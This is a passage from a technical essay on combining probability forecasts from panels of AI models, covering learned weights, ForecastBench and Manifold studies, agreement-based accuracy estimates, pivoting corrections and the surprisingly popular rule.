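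Estimated weights need more questions to beat equal weights when the agents are similar in accuracy. If the second agent scored 0.155 instead of 0.18, the designer would need about 1,300 questions, because equal weights would already be almost optimal. Larger panels also need more questions, because estimating each extra weight worsens the expected score by about the same amount. For a panel of 15, estimating fourteen free weights from 160 questions would worsen the score by about 0.013, more than the 0.009 that mixed panels gained by exchanging forecasts on Metaculus questions. Pulling the estimated weights towards equality reduces this loss.

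Roger Cooke's method for weighting human experts needs fewer questions because it asks for more in each answer. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for perhaps ten quantities that the organizer knows and they don't. An expert's weight depends on calibration and on how narrow the ranges are, and poorly calibrated experts can get no weight at all. Ten questions are enough to expose severe overconfidence, because a calibrated expert has less than a 0.2% chance of five or more answers falling outside their 90% ranges. Ten yes/no forecasts would reveal much less. To use this method on AI agents, the organizer would need quantities that the models hadn't seen in training.

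Weighting by past performance has also helped in pooling human forecasts. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) reports that prediction markets were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts. Team forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. Several things differed in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much the performance weights contributed.

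### Pairs of weaker models

ForecastBench has enough resolved questions to estimate weights precisely. *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, from September 2026, used ForecastBench records to test whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. The researchers arranged 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with over 1,000 subquestions that every member had answered. They set aside the most accurate model in each group and formed all 1,121 possible pairs from the rest. The learned rules gave each model in a pair its own weight.

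| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best model | Groups with at least one such pair |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 11 of 16 |
| Plain mean | 6.2% | 8 of 16 |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 7.5% | 8 of 16 |
| Log-odds mean | 4.6% | 8 of 16 |

The last column overstates how well the pairs do, because a group counts as a success if any of its pairs did well on the test questions. The largest group had 136 pairs and only 533 test subquestions, which left a margin of error of about 0.012 on the best model's score. Some pair could easily win by luck, and nobody could have known beforehand which one. The best model's score also partly reflects luck, since the researchers identified it on the same questions, but it was competing with only 17 other models. A fair test would use the training questions to choose both the pair and the best single model.

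The 28.1% figure means that a pair drawn at random from this collection, with learned weights, would have fallen short of the group's best model 72% of the time. It doesn't depend on picking a winning pair after seeing the results.

The researchers' data split may also favor the learned weights. They divided each group's subquestions at random into a training half and a test half, without regard to date, whereas in real use a designer learns weights from past questions and applies them to later ones. Some ForecastBench questions also have several related subquestions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain only in the first. The random split could put these in different halves, which would inflate the measured accuracy of learned weights, as it would for a fitted recalibration. The researchers kept related subquestions together only in their separate analyses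 of topics such as politics and finance.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from combining two models. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and in the five groups with the clearest gains, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. One such pair had weights of 0.45 and 0.23, which turn two forecasts of 60% into a pooled forecast of 41%. Weights this low reduce every forecast, which helps if the models' forecasts tend to be too high, but a designer could do the same to a single model. In seven other groups, made up mostly of newer models, the best pair's weights added up to almost exactly 1, and the gains were less clear.

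Results from one of the five groups support this explanation. With learned weights on probabilities, 27 of the group's 28 pairs beat the best model, so it hardly mattered which models a pair contained. Only 2 pairs beat it with learned weights on log-odds, which can't turn two forecasts of 60% into anything below 50% and so can't correct a lean towards yes in the same way.

The researchers' comparison with recalibrated single models doesn't settle whether the unequal weights helped. At least one recalibrated model matched the group's best model in 7 of the 16 groups, and at least one pair did in 11, but there were many more pairs than models. Recalibrating the plain mean of each pair would be a better control, because it would keep both models and remove only the unequal weights. Larger panels did little better than pairs. At least one three-model panel matched the best model in 12 groups,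 and the count was 11 for panels of four and 11 for panels of five.

### Fifteen models and 94 clean questions

In July 2026, Douven learned weights from far fewer questions. Fifteen models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, forecast 254 questions from the play-money market Manifold without searching for news. Douven fitted the learned methods on 160 questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended.

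| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Formula using two models | 0.243 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Logistic regression, which gives each model a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, beat the plain mean by 0.072. But always forecasting 50%, regardless of the 15 models, would have beaten the mean by 0.063, so much of the gain may come from hedging. Moving a forecast from 0.9 to 0.6 raises its squared error by 0.15 if the event happens and lowers it by 0.45 if it doesn't. Hedging can therefore greatly improve an overconfident forecaster's average while making many individual forecasts worse. The regression was in fact better than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions.

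The regression's forecasts did seem to contain some information about which events were more likely. When a question that resolved yes was paired with one that resolved no, the yes question had the higher forecast 63% of the time. The figure for the mean was 50%, which is no better than chance. With 94 questions, the 95% interval around the 63% is roughly 52% to 75%.

Douven argues that the regression benefits from independent errors and doesn't simply defer to the best models. The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were and −0.08 with its accuracy rank. With only 15 models, the first correlation falls just short of statistical significance. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a large weight often meant that the regression moved away from a model's forecast. Negative weights can be right when errors are highly correlated, but 160 questions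 are few for estimating 15 weights, so some of the signs may be due to chance.

Douven also looked for a simple formula that imitates the neural network. The simplest useful one needs only the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_{\text{Gemini}}-p_{\text{Haiku}})}}$$

The difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so this formula can only produce forecasts between 0.27 and 0.73. If both models forecast 95%, it gives 50%. Its score of 0.243 is further evidence that hedging helped on these questions. That score isn't a clean test either, because the network the formula approximates had trained on 48 of the 94 questions.

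Weighting models by their scores on old questions can reward memory instead of skill. On the first 208 questions Douven collected, most of which resolved before the newest models' training data ended, the mean of the five small models scored 35.8% worse than the mean of the ten larger ones. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Douven's regression had the same problem, because the 160 questions used to fit it were the potentially contaminated ones.

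### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A new model has no clean track record, but a designer can estimate its accuracy from how often it agrees with others. Suppose three models answer yes/no questions, make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. If x and z are the accuracies of two of them, the rate A at which they agree satisfies

$$2A-1=(2x-1)(2z-1)$$

Three models give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers.

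Ai and colleagues use this principle to set weights. Their weighted vote of four models from different developers was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on each of their three datasets. On one, a general-knowledge exam, the best single model was still more accurate than the weighted vote.

The method's weakness is that it assumes models make mistakes independently. Two models that share mistakes agree more often, so the method overrates both. It still beat a majority vote when Ai and colleagues included two models from each developer, but they tested it on exam-style and classification tasks. In forecasting, the luck of each outcome also affects all the forecasters, and agreement between them can't reveal errors they all make.

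### Correcting for shared information

Another approach also asks each forecaster to predict the average of the others' forecasts. Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed it in 2019 in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. A plain mean gives too much weight to shared information, because every forecast includes it. The forecasters' predictions of one another help to separate this shared information from what each knows privately.

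Suppose a crowd of judges estimates how often a coin lands heads. All of them see the same ten flips, eight of which are heads. Each judge also sees ten private flips. The coin is fair, so the private flips average 50% heads across a large crowd.

1. Each judge gives the shared and private flips equal weight. The mean estimate is halfway between 80% and 50%, which is 65%.
2. Each judge then predicts the others' average. The judge knows that the others saw the same 80%, but has to guess their private flips, and the best guess is the judge's own estimate. These guesses average 65%, so the mean prediction is halfway between 80% and 65%, which is 72.5%.
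3. The mean estimate is 7.5 points below the mean prediction, so the private flips must point down. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" moves the estimate by the same amount again, to 57.5%.

The minimal pivot is $2\bar f-\bar g$, where $\bar f$ is the mean estimate and $\bar g$ is the mean prediction of others' estimates. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes moving twice as far from the mean estimate, to $3\bar f-2\bar g$, which gives exactly 50% here. Rilling proves that in a very large crowd that fits the model, this is the largest correction of its kind that never does worse on average than the mean estimate, whatever the mix of shared and private information.

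AI panels are usually small, and that changes which correction is best. The table gives the expected squared error for a fair coin, averaged over all possible outcomes of the flips.

| Rule | Weight on the shared flips | Error with three judges | Error with a very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 0.0083 | 0.0063 |
| Minimal pivot | 25% | 0.0063 | 0.0016 |
| Neutral pivot | 0% | 0.0083 | 0 |

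Three judges see 40 different flips between them, ten of which are shared, so the shared flips should get a quarter of the weight, as they do under the minimal pivot. The neutral pivot gives them no weight, which is right only if the crowd has so many private flips that ten more hardly matter.

Rilling compared these rules on twelve sets of human judgments, with crowds of 46 to 165 people. The neutral pivot had a lower error than the mean on all twelve. Some of the gains were large, but they were small on the two forecasting sets, both about basketball games. The neutral pivot lowered the Brier score from about 0.190 to 0.179 in one round of a tournament and from 0.188 to 0.186 in another. The first of these gains was not statistically significant. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot helped most when the true probability was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 1.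 Forecasts of unlikely events may therefore benefit less.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, uses the same second question to choose between answers. It picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, explain it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

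$$0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 80\%=92\%$$

Only 80% say yes, fewer than predicted. The other 20% say no, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks no.

The rule can work even if nobody is certain of the answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) gives an example in which 70% of people receive a clue that points to the wrong answer. Everyone knows that 70% of people would receive this clue if it were wrong and 90% if it were right. Nobody knows which case applies, so everyone predicts a share between 70% and 90%. The actual share is 70%, which is below the average prediction, so the clue must be wrong. This reasoning requires people to know how common each clue would be in both cases. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) shows that it can also fail if there are three or more possible answers.

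Pivoting adjusts a number in proportion to the gap between the average answer and the average prediction, while the surprisingly popular rule uses only the direction of that gap. A small error in the predictions can therefore make the rule overturn a large majority, which is risky for a panel whose majority is usually right.

### Tests on language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried the surprisingly popular rule on five open models, which answered each question 25 times and predicted what percentage of language models would say yes. On 100 forecasting questions, neither the rule nor a majority vote did better than chance. This result is weak evidence about the rule, because each model alone was also right only about half the time. The models had to answer yes or no without evidence, so they had no knowledge for any pooling method to extract.

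The surprisingly popular answer was wrong on 80% of 35 yes/no questions from a very hard exam. The paper's appendix contradicts this result from the main text by describing large gains from choosing the surprisingly popular answer on this exam. The exam's creators had removed questions that leading models could answer, so the opposite of what models suggest should be right unusually often there.

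Other tests also favor plain voting. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 pieces of code. The surprisingly popular rule and several related methods were each about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. They reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%, but a forecasting panel can improve calibration more directly by recalibrating. In their simulation, Ai and colleagues found that the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. They argue that the rule corrects for a crowd's systematic mistakes, and that a capable set of models makes fewer of those than a human crowd.

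### Whether copies can predict one another

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict one another's answers much better than they judge whether their own are correct. The corrections, however, need agents to mispredict the panel's average in a way that reveals their private information. If every agent predicted the average perfectly, $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ would be equal and pivoting would change nothing.

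Copies of one model that read the same documents differ only by chance, so none of them has information the others lack. Any consistent gap between their forecasts and their predictions of one another's forecasts is probably due to a tendency of the model. For example, it might always predict that its peers will be more cautious than it is. If the copies forecast 70% on average and predict that the others will average 65%, the minimal pivot gives 75%, which extremizes the forecast by an amount that nobody has tested.

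Copies that read different documents have private knowledge, and the designer can tell them which documents the others have seen. In the simple model of InfoDelphi's evidence, where three agents share ten documents and split another ten, the plain mean gives the shared documents 75% of the weight when they should get 50%. The minimal pivot would lower that to 56%. If s² is the error variance of one document, the pooled forecast's error variance would fall from s²/16 to s²/19.7, almost as low as the s²/20 from weighting all 20 documents equally. This assumes that agents weigh evidence and predict their peers as well as the model's ideal judges. Exchanging the documents could achieve the same thing without that assumption, so the pivot is most useful when agents can't share what they have read.

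The timing of the second question also matters. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents took part in group discussions of a policy that 80% of the group privately opposed. Afterwards, the researchers asked dissenting agents what share of the group privately opposed it. The average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi K2.7. The agents underestimated the opposition because they took public agreement for private belief. Designers should therefore ask for predictions along with the private forecasts, before the agents have any contact with each other.

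The second question adds only one number to each agent's answer, so a designer can collect predictions for a while before using them. Once questions have resolved, the best size of correction for the panel is

$$\psi=\frac{\sum_q(\bar f_q-\bar g_q)(y_q-\bar f_q)}{\sum_q(\bar f_q-\bar g_q)^2}$$

where q runs over the questions and y is the outcome. A value of 1 supports the minimal pivot and 2 the neutral pivot, while a value near 0 means that the predictions don't help. Rilling found values above 1 in all twelve sets of human judgments. For an AI panel, the designer should recalibrate the mean forecast first, since otherwise a high ψ might only show that the model is too cautious. Fitting ψ means estimating one number for the whole panel instead of one for each agent, so it needs fewer resolved questions than learning a full set of weights.
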